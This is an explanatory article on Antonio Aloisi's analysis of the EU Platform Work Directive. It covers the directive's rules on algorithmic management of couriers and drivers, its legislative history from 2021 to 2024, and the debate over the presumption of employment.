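# Antonio Aloisi on the algorithmic management rules of the EU Platform Work Directive

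## What is the Platform Work Directive, and what has Aloisi written about it?

The Platform Work Directive is a law the European Union adopted in October 2024 to improve the working conditions of people who earn money through apps and websites such as Uber, Deliveroo and Glovo. It has two main parts. One makes it easier for these people to show that they are employees when their contracts classify them as self-employed. The other regulates the software that platforms use to assign, monitor and price work, and was the EU's first legislation on that practice. Antonio Aloisi, a professor of labour law at IE University in Madrid, has written about the directive since the European Commission proposed it in December 2021, nearly always with co-authors.

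### A courier and her app

A courier who delivers restaurant meals by bicycle gets her orders through the company's app, at a fee she had no part in setting. Software chooses her from the couriers nearby. It tracks her phone's location while she rides, then stores her delivery time, the customer's rating and any orders she turned down. If her figures get worse, she may drop in an internal ranking and lose the better-paid evening slots, or be locked out of her account. She has no supervisor to ask about these decisions and may never learn the reasons for them.

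A digital labour platform is a company that uses an app or website to organise paid work that individuals do for its customers. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the term covers online work such as tagging data, as well as rides, deliveries and cleaning. It excludes websites that only advertise services and businesses whose main purpose is to rent out things such as holiday flats. The directive uses "person performing platform work" for anyone who works through a platform, employed or not. A "platform worker" is someone who has an employment relationship or whom the law treats as having one. Some of the directive's rights apply only to platform workers.

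The courier is subject to algorithmic management, the use of software to do all or part of what managers do: assign, monitor, evaluate, pay and discipline. EU law now distinguishes automated monitoring systems, which track her location and log her ratings, from automated decision-making systems, which take or support decisions that significantly affect her. Those decisions include whether she gets the order, what it pays and whether her account stays open.

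Her contract probably says she is self-employed. That is correct if she really sets her own prices and builds up her own customers. But if the company directs and controls her work, it has misclassified her, and she is missing out on paid leave, sick pay, limits on working time and, where one exists, the minimum wage. By December 2021, courts in the EU had issued more than 100 decisions on such disputes, and in most of them judges ruled that the people were employees.

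*De-gigging the labour market?* (Aloisi and Potocka-Sionek, 2022) describes a vicious circle between control by software and employment status. Close control by software is evidence that a courier is an employee, but she cannot see how the software works, which makes the control hard to prove. As long as she counts as self-employed, she also mostly lacks the collective rights that employees could use to find out. Rules that force the platform to disclose how its systems work can therefore help her in a lawsuit about her status, in addition to any other use they have.

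The usual figures for the size of this workforce come from the European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2021), which accompanied the proposal. The Commission estimated that more than 28 million people in the EU worked through platforms and expected 43 million by 2025. Over 90 per cent of platforms treated these people as self-employed, and the Commission thought that most of the workers really were. It estimated that 5.5 million people, about one in five, might be misclassified, and took the other 22.5 million to be correctly classified. It also estimated that some 55 per cent of platform workers earned less than their country's net hourly minimum wage, and that platform workers spent 8.9 unpaid hours a week looking or waiting for tasks, on top of 12.6 hours of paid tasks.

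All of these numbers are forecasts or estimates, not headcounts. The 43 million was a forecast, and the European Labour Authority (ELA) still gives it as an estimate in *Undeclared work and bogus self-employment in the platform economy*. The Commission expected the law to reach only some of the people whose employment status was in doubt. Aloisi and Georgiou (2022), in *Two steps forward, one step back*, cite its projection that between 1.7 and 4.1 million people would gain worker status.

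### What kind of law it is

The European Union's *Types of legislation* explains that a directive sets a goal that all EU countries must reach and leaves each of them to devise its own laws for reaching it. A regulation, such as the 2016 General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on the processing of personal data, applies as it stands across the whole EU. The Commission chose a directive for platform work so that countries could keep their own concepts of "worker" and "self-employed". The courier therefore gets most of her new rights from the laws her own parliament enacts to implement the directive, a step known as transposition. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to complete it.

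Under the directive's second chapter, the law presumes an employment relationship once facts indicate direction and control by the platform, and the platform has to prove that there is none. The third chapter, on algorithmic management, requires platforms to tell people about their automated systems, have humans oversee those systems, and explain and review important decisions. Much of this chapter also protects self-employed couriers.

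### How algorithms came into the plan

Aloisi and Potocka-Sionek found from the Commission's papers that its work programme for 2021 announced a proposal on fair working conditions and adequate social protection, and that algorithmic management was added only with the consultation that followed. The Commission must consult European unions and employers' organisations twice before it proposes a law on social policy. The first round ran from 24 February to 7 April 2021, according to the European Commission's *Commission proposals to improve the working conditions of people* (2021). Algorithmic management was one of seven policy areas in that round that might need improvement, along with employment status, working conditions, social protection, collective representation, cross-border work and training. By the second round, from 15 June to 15 September, it was one of three main concerns, along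 with misclassification and the cross-border nature of the work.

Platforms and employers' organisations agreed that understandable algorithms, human oversight and redress were important, but argued that existing law already secured them. Unions and platform workers' representatives replied that the rights in the GDPR were too general for platform work, and that the AI Act, then still a proposal, took too little account of employment. They wanted binding rights to transparency, oversight, redress and consultation. They also asked for a ban on automated suspension and termination of accounts, and for a right to carry ratings from one platform to another, since a courier who switches loses the good ratings she has built up. The two sides did not agree to negotiate a deal of their own, and the Commission went ahead with legislation.

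The Commission sided with the unions on the main point. In its impact assessment, the study that accompanies a proposal, it found that some existing laws left out the self-employed, others left out workers, and the GDPR gave workers no collective rights they could act on. It rejected non-binding guidance, which platforms and some national authorities had favoured. It also dropped portable ratings because it judged the cost of making platforms' rating systems compatible disproportionate, especially for small companies.

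The Commission also confined the rules to platforms, against the wishes of unions and some national authorities. It argued that algorithmic management was, so far, more or less specific to platform work. That is hard to reconcile with an estimate in the same impact assessment, quoted by Aloisi and Potocka-Sionek, that between 72 and 101 million people in the EU were exposed to algorithmic management at work, at least to some extent. A better argument was that a law for all "workers" would have excluded the self-employed, who make up most of the people on platforms.

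Article 153 of the EU treaties, on working conditions, lets the EU legislate only for workers. To cover the self-employed, the Commission used Article 16, on the protection of personal data, an option it had not mentioned in its second consultation document. Article 16 supports only rules about personal data, so self-employed couriers get the right to an explanation but are not covered by the provisions on health and safety. It is not obvious why the EU could not have used Article 16 to adopt similar rules for warehouse and office staff.

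### From proposal to law, 2021–2024

The Commission published its proposal on 9 December 2021. To become law, it needed approval from the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments vote. A majority in the Council requires 55 per cent of the states, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

*The EU Directive on Platform Work*, a case study on occupational safety, dates Parliament's report to 12 December 2022 and the Council's position to 12 June 2023. Parliament wanted a presumption of employment without mandatory criteria and stricter human oversight of decisions. The governments in the Council weakened the presumption and added a clause letting national authorities decline to apply it in certain cases. After six rounds of talks, the negotiators reached a deal on 13 December 2023.

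The deal lasted nine days, until the governments' ambassadors in Brussels found on 22 December that they had no majority for it. Liboreiro (2024), in *EU deal on platform workers falls apart, pushing law into limbo*, names nine states that objected: France, the Czech Republic, Ireland, Greece, Finland, Sweden, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. The International Organisation of Employers (IOE) counts twelve, adding Italy, Hungary and Bulgaria. The objecting states thought that Spain, which chaired the Council that half-year, had moved too far from the June position.

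Belgium took over the chair in January 2024 and collected the governments' main concerns in a note, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive* (2024). All the listed concerns are about the chapter on employment status, and none is about algorithmic management. They include which criteria should trigger the presumption, whether it should apply in tax, criminal and social security proceedings, and what should follow when a platform fails to rebut it.

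The Belgians reached a new deal with Parliament on 8 February. It dropped the EU-wide criteria and left national law to determine what counts as direction and control. This deal also failed, on 16 February. Germany abstained because its coalition could not agree on a position. Greece and Estonia abstained too, and France said it could not support the text as it stood. Agence Europe's *Digital platform workers, Member States once again reject provisional agreement* gives France's reasons. France found the text imprecise, and pointed out that the Commission had needed to explain that very week what an "effective" presumption meant. It feared that the wording would oblige states to achieve a result, when it should only set an objective. It also complained that 27 different national regimes would exist side by side, although it had rejected common criteria two months earlier.

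Blocking a law in the Council takes at least four governments, so losing one was enough to break the block. Estonia and Greece both switched to supporting the text when the employment ministers met on 11 March, as DW reported in *EU states agree to regulate Deliveroo, Uber workers' rights* (2024). Table.Briefings' *Platform work council agreement without France and Germany* (2024) reports that 25 ministers were in favour, France was against and Germany abstained. The ministers were deciding on the text of 8 February.

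Spain voted in favour, but in a statement attached to the Council of the European Union's *Draft minutes* (2024), its government called the presumption "weak and unambitious" and warned that each country could now choose its own version. Uber, which had lobbied against the first draft, was pleased for much the same reason. It thought the governments had voted to keep the status quo, with workers' status still decided by each country and each court.

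Spain had no complaint about the algorithmic management chapter. Its statement noted that the wording was still what the negotiators had agreed in December. Aloisi, Silvia Rainone and Nicola Countouris had written in January, in Social Europe's *Platform-work directive*, that this chapter attracted "rather less opposition" than the presumption, and the Belgian list supports their observation. Governments may have liked the chapter, or they may have focused on the part of the law that could turn millions of contractors into employees with a minimum wage and social insurance.

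Parliament approved the text on 24 April 2024 by 554 votes to 56, with 24 abstentions (European Parliament, *Improving working conditions of persons working through digital labour platforms*, 2024). The Council adopted it on 14 October. By then even France was in favour, and only Germany abstained (Agence Europe, *EU Council adopts directive on digital platform workers*, 2024). The EU published the directive in its Official Journal on 11 November.

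### Aloisi's writings on the directive

Aloisi teaches European and comparative labour law, and with Valerio De Stefano, a law professor at York University in Toronto, he wrote the book *Your Boss Is an Algorithm* (2022). He also advises institutions on algorithmic management and has worked on studies of the subject for the Commission, so he comments on the directive as someone with a foot in the policy process. His main writings on it are these:

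- December 2021, with De Stefano: an article in the online magazine Social Europe on the day of the proposal, which praised the wide reach of the algorithmic management rules.
- April 2022, with Despoina Georgiou: the post on the blog of the Ada Lovelace Institute, critical of both the presumption and the algorithmic management chapter.
- July 2022, with Nastazja Potocka-Sionek, then a doctoral researcher at the European University Institute in Florence: *De-gigging the labour market?*, in the Italian Labour Law e-Journal, his central text on the algorithmic management rules.
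- 2023, with Rainone and Countouris: *An unfinished task?*, a working paper for the International Labour Organization (ILO) that compares the proposal with existing EU and international labour standards.
- January 2024, with Rainone and Countouris: the Social Europe article on the deadlock in the Council.
- March 2024, with De Stefano: Social Europe's *‘Gig’ workers in Europe*, a favourable first verdict on the compromise, five days after the ministers' vote.
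- 2024, with Rainone: a policy brief on the directive for the European Trade Union Institute (ETUI), a research centre in Brussels.
- 2025, with Potocka-Sionek and Ratti: an article on the adopted directive in the Common Market Law Review.

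## What must platforms disclose, explain and have a person review?

The Commission's proposal set out the algorithmic management rules in Articles 6 to 10, and Article 10 extended most of them to the self-employed. In the adopted directive, they are in Articles 7 to 15. When Aloisi and Potocka-Sionek assessed the proposal in 2022, they expected the wording to change substantially, and it did, mostly in the courier's favour. Potocka-Sionek (2024) later went through the final text article by article in *Gestión de algoritmos. El caso del trabajo en plataformas*.

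### Disclosure of systems, parameters and weights

Under Article 6 of the proposal, which the Council of the European Union circulated in December 2021, a platform had to tell people about its automated systems by their first working day. For automated monitoring systems, it only had to list the kinds of action it tracked, including customer ratings. For automated decision-making systems, it also had to disclose the kinds of decision involved, the main parameters and their relative importance, and the grounds for suspending an account or refusing pay. A courier, for example, would learn that delivery speed counts and roughly how much compared with her ratings.

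Aloisi and Potocka-Sionek found the list for decision-making systems very comprehensive, but they criticised the split into two lists as "somewhat artificial". A platform records a courier's movements so that it can give her orders and penalise her. The same data feed algorithms that infer more about her, such as how likely she is to accept a badly paid order, and that narrow the options her app shows her. Her response to those options then becomes new monitoring data. Aloisi and Potocka-Sionek feared that a law treating monitoring and decision-making as separate activities would overlook the employer's power, which is exercised through both.

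The directive keeps the two definitions, but the lists of what platforms must disclose about each kind of system are now more alike. Under Article 9 of the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on improving working conditions in platform work* (2024), platforms must also disclose which data they monitor, why and how they do it, and who receives the data. Most other duties in the chapter apply to both kinds of system, but the right to an explanation covers only decisions that an automated decision-making system takes or supports. If a courier's punctuality score falls, she probably can't demand reasons until the score is used in a decision about her. But a scoring tool that feeds into suspensions arguably "supports" decisions and so falls under both definitions. The objection is right about how the software works, but it has less practical force against the adopted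 text than it had against the proposal.

They also worried that narrow definitions go out of date and that companies can design systems to avoid them. The directive partly deals with this by requiring platforms to disclose every category of automated decision that affects people "in any manner". The bans on certain data and the health and safety rules apply just as broadly, but the requirements for human oversight and human review do not.

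Platforms must now announce changes before they make them. Couriers get a concise version of the information and can ask for the full one, workers' representatives get the full version without having to ask, and job applicants learn about the systems used in recruitment before recruitment starts. Potocka-Sionek sees a gap on pay, because platforms must give the grounds for refusing payment but not for changing the rate. This may be too pessimistic, since the provision ends with "any decision of equivalent or detrimental effect", which could include a pay cut, and platforms must disclose the main parameters of a pricing system anyway.

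The proposal did not make ratings portable, as the 2022 article noted. Article 9(6) now lets a courier have her ratings and reviews sent directly to another platform, free of charge, whereas the GDPR's portability right covers only data she provided herself. But the other platform does not have to take her old ratings into account, and a score of 4.8 on one app may mean little on another.

### Data that platforms may not use

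The proposal let platforms process only data "strictly necessary" for the contract. It banned them from processing data on a person's emotional state, health (with exceptions taken from the GDPR) or private conversations, and from collecting data while the person was neither working nor offering to work. Aloisi and Potocka-Sionek welcomed the added legal certainty.

Article 7 of the directive has a longer list of bans, which also protect applicants. Platforms may not use data to predict whether someone will exercise a fundamental right, for instance by taking part in collective action. They may not infer ethnic origin, migration status, political opinions, religion, disability, health, union membership or sexual orientation. They also may not identify a person by searching for her face in a database of many people, although they may compare her selfie with her own earlier photo where data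 protection law permits it.

The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union widened the bans in most respects, but they dropped the general rule and replaced the ban on processing health data with a ban on inferring someone's health. Potocka-Sionek prefers the specific list because it is easier to apply, and the GDPR's general principles still govern whatever falls outside it. In the preamble, the lawmakers also rejected consent as a basis for processing this data, because people who depend on an app for work can't freely refuse, but they did not repeat this in the articles.

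Article 8 is entirely new. The GDPR requires a data-protection impact assessment, a study of the risks to people's rights, when a company plans high-risk processing. The directive always classifies platforms' monitoring and decision-making systems as high-risk. Platforms must ask couriers and their representatives for their views and give the finished assessment to workers' representatives. Potocka-Sionek notes that the directive doesn't specify the details of that consultation.

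### Human oversight

Article 7 of the proposal required platforms to check regularly how individual automated decisions affected working conditions, and to have enough competent staff to do so. Platforms could not punish these staff for overriding automated decisions. They also had to assess the risks to employees' health and safety, and could not use their systems to put "undue pressure" on employees. Aloisi and Potocka-Sionek compared these duties to due diligence. They liked that platforms would have to look for harm in advance, but regretted that the proposal contained little about documenting the results or notifying workers' representatives and labour authorities.

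Article 10 of the directive addresses much of that complaint. Platforms must carry out an evaluation at least every two years, involve workers' representatives and send them the results, which couriers and authorities can also request. The evaluation must cover equal treatment, which the proposal did not mention. A platform that finds a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed someone's rights, must act to prevent a repeat, if necessary by switching the system off.

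Potocka-Sionek thinks two years is too long for software that changes quickly, and would have preferred an evaluation whenever a platform introduces a new system. Her bigger objection is that platforms assess themselves. No outside auditor checks the remedy, and she describes national authorities as having only a right to information. That somewhat understates their powers, because under Article 24 data protection authorities enforce the data protection aspects of Articles 7 to 11. They can use their GDPR powers and impose fines of up to 20 million euros or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Her criticism is stronger for health and safety, which now has its own Article 12 that Article 24 doesn't give data protection authorities the power to enforce. Article 12 sets no timetable for the risk assessment, and courts will have to work out what "undue pressure" means.

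The biggest addition to the proposal is Article 10(5), which requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a person's account or contract, or any other decision that harms them as much. Potocka-Sionek interprets it as a response to experts who had called for a ban on "robo-firing", including Ponce Del Castillo (2023) in *Regulating algorithmic management in the Platform Work Directive*. Article 10(5) has no exceptions, unlike the GDPR's restriction on fully automated decisions, which exempts those necessary for a contract.

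It also sets no standard for what the human must do. Article 10 requires the staff who oversee the systems to have competence, training and authority, and Article 11 requires the same of the contact person who explains decisions. Neither expressly requires it of whoever approves a suspension, so a platform could try to comply by having an employee click "confirm" several hundred times a day.

### Explanation and human review

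Token approval of this kind is an old problem under the GDPR. Its Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. People subject to such decisions can ask for a human to intervene and contest the outcome. But if an employee signs off what the software proposes, the company can argue that a person decided and that Article 22 doesn't apply. European data protection regulators rejected this argument in 2017 guidance for cases where the human rubber-stamps the result, but companies continued to use it in court.

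In 2021, in cases brought by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Ola and Uber, the Amsterdam district court gave what commentators called the first judicial recognition of a GDPR right to an explanation of an algorithmic decision, though the drivers lost many of their claims. The Court of Appeal ruled on 4 April 2023. According to Potocka-Sionek's account of the Ola case, it gave the drivers access to data including their "fraud probability score" and "earning profile". It also reversed the district court's finding that there was no proof Ola made automated decisions based on the fraud score. It excluded another system, Guardian, which looked for irregularities, because Ola showed that its staff would contact passengers before taking any action.

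The Uber drivers had mixed results in court. In one case, the court accepted Uber's demand that they specify which data they wanted, which is hard to do without knowing what the company holds. In another, about accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud, the appeal judges found that human involvement was little more than symbolic and applied Article 22 of the GDPR. A token sign-off therefore doesn't always let a company avoid that article. But the drivers needed two rounds of litigation to get this ruling, and much depended on evidence about internal procedures that only the companies had.

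Article 8 of the proposal avoided this dispute by covering any significant decision that an automated system takes *or supports*. This is one reason Aloisi and Potocka-Sionek considered the article "arguably the most innovative aspect" of the draft. Another is that the GDPR mentions an explanation of individual decisions only in its preamble, and scholars had argued for years about whether a right to one existed. The proposal gave the right its own article and added a contact person, written reasons for the most serious decisions, and a review on request.

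In their view, platforms can comply without publishing code. A list of causes and effects would be enough, for example that a courier who turns down a certain number of orders loses priority for evening slots. To produce such a list on demand, a company has to design its systems from the start so that it can explain what they do. The courier can use the list to adjust her behaviour or as evidence in a claim about discrimination or safety, and unions can use it in test cases.

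The EU Court of Justice has since strengthened the GDPR. Case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025, arose when an Austrian mobile phone company refused someone a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the person concerned can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a mathematical formula alone is not enough. A company that invokes trade secrets must show the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on each side. The ruling eases two weaknesses that Potocka-Sionek had listed in 2024, the vagueness of "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the protection of intellectual property. The decision must still be solely automated, however, so a courier whose suspension a manager genuinely considered still needs the directive.

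Article 11 of the directive keeps the right to an explanation, which can now be oral or written. Platforms must give written reasons by the day a suspension or similar decision takes effect, and the list of decisions that require them is now open-ended. Representatives can request a review on a courier's behalf. But platforms now have two weeks to reply instead of one, which the proposal had allowed only as an option for small and medium-sized companies. A courier locked out of her account can lose another week's income as a result. Potocka-Sionek would also have liked advance notice of dismissals, and points to a 2022 Ontario law that requires two weeks' written notice before a platform removes a worker's access.

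She argues that workers value concrete explanations and human review more than general information about algorithms. She cites a survey of British platform workers in which 22 per cent chose human review of automated decisions as useful, compared with 12 per cent who chose information about algorithms together with a right to a personal explanation. The survey is weak evidence that workers value explanations, because the less popular option included one. But it suggests that some workers care more about getting a decision changed than about understanding it.

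### Information and consultation

Article 9 of the proposal required platforms to inform and consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing automated systems. The representatives could bring in an expert, at the platform's expense if it had more than 500 platform workers in the country. Aloisi and Potocka-Sionek approved of the rule, and suggested that the drafters had avoided the term "trade unions" to include grassroots groups. They regretted that it left out the self-employed, as it still does.

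The directive lowers the threshold for a paid expert to 250 workers (Article 13). The Commission had proposed that platforms directly consult employees who have no representatives, but Article 14 only requires platforms to inform them. This may affect a large share of couriers, since many never meet a colleague, let alone elect a representative.

### A courier's suspension, step by step

Suppose a platform suspends a courier's account on 1 March after a run of late deliveries. She is an employee, and her country has written the directive's rules into its law. (If she were self-employed and counted as a "business user" under a separate EU regulation, Article 11 would not apply to her.)

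By her first working day she should have received a document explaining that the app logs delivery times, for what purpose and who sees them. It should also have told her how heavily lateness weighs in decisions about her account, and that it can lead to suspension. If the platform later gave punctuality more weight, it had to tell her beforehand. From 1 March she has these rights:

| What she gets | From whom | By when |
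|---|---|---|
| Written reasons for the suspension, which a human must have decided | The platform | 1 March |
| An explanation, and a conversation about the facts | The platform's contact person | "Without undue delay" after she asks |
| Full details of the systems, and a transfer of her ratings | The platform | On request, with no fixed number of days |
| A precise written reply to her request for a review | The platform | Two weeks after the request |
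| Reversal of the suspension if it infringed her rights, or compensation if reversal is impossible | The platform | 15 March for the reversal |

The last two deadlines are inconsistent. The period for correcting an unlawful decision starts on the day of the decision, but the period for the reply starts when she asks for a review. If she asks on 10 March, the reply is due on the 24th, nine days after the platform should have restored her account. National legislators could fix this.

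If the reply doesn't satisfy her, she can complain to the data protection authority or go to court, with a union acting for her if she likes. The judge can order the platform to hand over evidence, including confidential material. The platform may not dismiss her for using these rights.

Suppose she learns that on most of the late orders she was waiting at restaurants for the food, and that the system counted those minutes against her. Aloisi and Potocka-Sionek mention waiting time as something a better algorithm would take into account. The directive lets her discover the problem, but no rule in the chapter plainly forbids the platform from counting the minutes. She would have to argue that the system puts undue pressure on her, or rely on her country's law on dismissal and discipline.

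### What Veale, Silberman and Binns warned about

Her case depends on what standard the human reviewer uses to judge the decision, a question Veale, Silberman and Binns (2023) raised about the draft in *Fortifying the algorithmic management provisions in the proposed Platform Work Directive*. A reviewer who only checks whether the software applied the platform's own rule correctly will uphold nearly every decision. The directive requires a "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated" reply, but that standard applies to the letter she receives, not to the decision. The platform has to reverse the decision only if it infringes her rights, and Article 11 does not specify which rights. Potocka-Sionek argues for a broad reading that includes at least those in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Until courts adopt a broad reading, the question of what standard reviewers should use remains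 mostly unsolved.

Veale and colleagues thought the proposal was well drafted overall, but they expected fierce lobbying and resistance and wanted legislators to rule out misreadings early. They asked for better transparency both before a system affects anyone and after an individual decision, and the directive does most of what one could hope for on this. They also expected that scattered workforces would be hard to represent. The directive now recognises representatives of the self-employed, but only where national law provides for them and only on data protection matters. Veale and colleagues called for realistic ambitions for digital channels where workers can talk to each other. Article 20 requires these channels to be private and secure, though couriers may not trust a chat function that their platform runs.

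They also identified a tension between monitoring the effects on workers and limiting data collection, and the directive has probably made it worse. Platforms must now evaluate whether their systems treat people equally, but checking whether an algorithm gives migrants worse orders requires knowing which couriers are migrants. Article 7 forbids platforms from using their automated systems to infer this, and the preamble rules out relying on couriers' consent. An anonymous survey or a study by outside researchers might get around this, but the directive provides for neither.

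## Can a person managed by an algorithm still be self-employed?

Under EU law, a person managed by an algorithm can still be self-employed. The directive gives rights to self-employed people whose work software assigns, monitors and prices, without making them employees. But such management is also evidence of employment, so a courier can use it to claim employee status even if her contract classifies her as self-employed. How hard this is depends largely on the presumption of employment.

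### How the presumption works

The presumption shifts the burden of proof. Once a courier establishes certain facts, the platform must prove that she is not an employee under national law.

The presumption applies only in court cases and administrative proceedings about employment status. It does not apply in tax, criminal or social security matters unless a country decides that it should. The courier or her representatives can start proceedings, and an authority such as the labour inspectorate must act if it thinks she might be misclassified. For contracts already running on 2 December 2026, the presumption covers only the period from that date. To claim holiday pay for earlier years, she has to rely on the older law.

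The EU institutions disagreed about which facts she should have to establish. The Commission's proposal listed five signs of control, and any two were enough:

- The platform sets her pay or caps it.
- It imposes binding rules on her appearance, her conduct towards customers or the way she does the work.
- It supervises her work or checks its quality, including by electronic means.
- It restricts her freedom to organise her work, for example to choose her hours, turn down tasks or send a substitute.
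- It restricts her ability to build up her own customers or work for others.

A courier whose app sets her fee and tracks her deliveries would have passed this test. The Council split one of the criteria into three and required three of the resulting seven, so she would have needed something more, such as penalties for turning down orders. *Implementing the Presumption of Employment of the Platform Work Directive* (Zografidis, 2025) says Parliament wanted platforms to carry the burden of proof from the start, with no criteria for her to meet. *EU acts on platform work* (Giovannone, 2024) instead describes Parliament's version as a presumption that required a majority of listed criteria. Zografidis's account is safer because he refers to the official table comparing the three texts.

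The adopted directive has no list of criteria. Under Article 5, the presumption applies where there are "facts indicating direction and control", and national law, collective agreements and practice determine what those facts are. Countries must also consider the case law of the EU Court of Justice. Their presumption must be effective and must not make it harder than before for people to establish their status.

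### How Aloisi's view changed

In *European Commission takes the lead in regulating platform work*, published in Social Europe on the day of the proposal, De Stefano and Aloisi welcomed the five criteria. The criteria drew on rulings that had reclassified platform workers as employees in several countries, including rulings by the supreme courts of France, Germany and Spain. De Stefano and Aloisi expected political agreement to be easier because national judges and legislators already knew the criteria, but the governments went on to argue about them for two years.

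Four months later, Aloisi was more critical. He and Georgiou argued that one criterion should be enough. Courts in Italy, Spain, France and the UK already used a more flexible idea of control, and requiring two criteria could make employment harder to prove than it was under their tests. A courier in one of those countries might then have been better off without the directive.

Aloisi and Georgiou also thought that some of the criteria could backfire. If a contract lets a courier send a substitute, the platform can present this as proof of her independence, even if she never sends one and has no real choice about it. They had in mind the Court of Justice's 2020 order in the Yodel case, about a British parcel courier. The order treats four freedoms as signs of self-employment: to use substitutes, to accept or refuse tasks, to work for others and to set one's own hours. It applies only if a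 person has all four, the independence is real and nothing else shows that she is subordinate to the company.

Courts have mostly been sceptical of substitution clauses. Wray (2026), in *The Platform Work Directive*, a guide for trade unions, cites research by the labour law scholar Christina Hießl on courts in 14 countries that had considered such clauses on delivery platforms. Only the UK Supreme Court saw them as an insurmountable barrier to employee status. But the directive requires countries to consider the Court of Justice's case law, so platforms can still cite Yodel.

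Aloisi next wrote about how much a presumption can do. In *An unfinished task?*, Aloisi, Rainone and Countouris (2023) treat deciding whom labour law covers as a key challenge for almost any attempt to regulate platform work, and examine the presumption as a legal device for doing so. In Social Europe in January 2024, they called it "merely a procedural device". It changes who has to prove what, but the outcome still depends on each country's definition of a worker, so the presumption helps less where that definition is narrower.

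They pointed out that Belgium's presumption of employment had barely helped misclassified workers since it took effect in 2023, whereas Spain's law on delivery riders had enabled labour inspectorates to penalise platforms that did not comply. This suggests that enforcement may matter as much as wording, although two countries are limited evidence.

By March 2024, the criteria were gone, and Aloisi and De Stefano were pleased. In Social Europe, they judged the final presumption weaker than Parliament's but more effective than the Commission's or the Council's. A fixed list goes out of date, and platforms can design around it. A company could, for instance, remove its cap on fees but keep control through rankings and penalties. Without a list, judges have to look at how the platform actually organises the work. Aloisi and De Stefano conceded that countries where platforms had lobbied successfully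 could now be even more lenient.

This fits Aloisi's 2022 complaint that an EU-wide list could set too high a threshold. It is harder to reconcile with the January 2024 article, because if narrow national definitions limit what the presumption can do, letting national law also define the trigger gives those definitions even more weight.

### Was the open wording a retreat?

Zografidis, of the Aristotle University of Thessaloniki, thinks it was. The Commission had set out to create a comprehensive framework against misclassification, and every draft had contained an EU-wide presumption, but there will instead be 27 national ones. Every member state already uses direction and control to identify employees, so he thinks the wording gives legislators very little guidance. It does at least rule out a law like Greece's, which presumed that people were *self-employed* if their contracts gave them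 certain freedoms.

Zografidis's best argument is that a presumption helps only when the fact that triggers it is easier to prove than the fact being presumed. In most countries, a courier who can show that the platform sets her pay and stops her from choosing her hours, refusing orders or sending a substitute has already proved that she is an employee, so she doesn't need a presumption. He therefore advises countries against copying the Commission's or the Council's list of signs of control. They could presume employment from the outset, which he considers the only certain way to comply, or they could require fewer and weaker signs, perhaps only one.

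A presumption of employment that applies from the outset might also conflict with the freedom to provide services. Giovannone cites a 2006 judgment against France in which the Court of Justice treated a presumption of employment as an obstacle to that freedom. The judgment long predates the directive, which expressly calls for a presumption, but a platform would probably cite it.

Zografidis and Aloisi both consider the Commission's list too rigid, and Zografidis cites the 2023 ILO paper in support. They differ on what happens once the list is gone. De Stefano and Aloisi's point about gaming holds only if national legislators also keep the wording open, and those legislators are free to write their own lists. According to Wray, employers in Poland proposed denying the presumption to anyone with even one of the four Yodel freedoms. Such a rule would probably breach the ban on making things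 harder for workers, but the proposal shows that lobbying has moved to national legislation.

In a 2026 report that Wray quotes, the Commission's expert group on transposition asks only for facts that make subordination "appear plausible or at least possible". This low threshold would meet most of Zografidis's objection, because showing that employment is possible is much easier than proving it. However, this is an expert group's view, and the Court of Justice may disagree.

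### How many people might change status

The Commission estimated that 5.5 million people were at risk of misclassification, and it expected 1.7 to 4.1 million of them, or 31 to 75 per cent, to gain worker status. In a passage quoted by the European Labour Authority (2025), the Commission thought it likely that most of the 5.5 million were misclassified. Aloisi and Georgiou took the 1.7 to 4.1 million figure as a sign that the proposal would miss many people who needed it.

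Aloisi, Rainone and Countouris confused the two in January 2024 when they wrote that Parliament expected the directive to reclassify 5.5 million people. The lower estimate does not apply to the adopted text either, because the Commission made it for its own proposal. The number of people who gain employee status will now depend on 27 national laws and on who enforces them.

### Why the algorithm rules cover both groups

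Platform workers who remain self-employed keep most of the rights in the directive's chapter on algorithmic management. According to Aloisi and Potocka-Sionek, the Commission reasoned that automated management affects people in much the same way whatever their contracts say, and that covering everyone adds no cost. Limiting these rights to employees would also give platforms another reason to avoid employing people.

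Article 153 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) covers only workers, so the directive needed another legal basis to cover the self-employed. Before it settled on Article 16, the Commission suggested Article 53 on self-employed activities, Article 114 on the single market, or the reserve power in Article 352. The employers' federation BusinessEurope (2022) objected that the directive needed a basis in the single-market articles to include the self-employed.

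Because Article 16 supports only rules about personal data, the chapter now divides as follows:

| Rules | Platform workers | Self-employed people |
|---|---|---|
| Data bans, impact assessment and disclosure (Articles 7–9) | Yes | Yes |
| Human oversight, and human decisions on suspensions (Article 10) | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation and review (Article 11) | Yes | Yes, unless they are "business users" |
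| Health and safety (Article 12) | Yes | No |
| Information and consultation on new systems (Articles 13–14) | Yes | No |

The exclusion of self-employed workers from the health and safety rules is hard to defend. A self-employed courier rides through the same traffic, under the same time pressure, as an employed one. Giovannone calls the exclusion "anachronistic" because the right to a safe workplace has recently become one of the core international labour standards. Early amendments would have removed the exclusion, but the final deal kept it.

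She also warns that the exception for business users could apply to many of the self-employed. It covers people who offer goods or services to consumers through an online intermediary in the course of their trade or profession. Another EU regulation gives these people some rights, including the right to know the main parameters behind rankings. The exception may be narrower than she fears. The Court of Justice has held that Uber is a transport company and not a mere digital intermediary, so its drivers could argue that they are not business users. Self-employed workers who are business users still have the right to have a human decide on a suspension, because the exception applies only to Article 11.

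### Does the law contradict itself?

Aloisi mainly objects to the idea that people under close algorithmic control can still count as self-employed. He and Georgiou wrote that national courts across Europe would treat that much control as enough to make someone an employee. A law that uses control to identify employees but also accepts it for the self-employed would risk being "self-defeating", and platforms could exploit the ambiguity.

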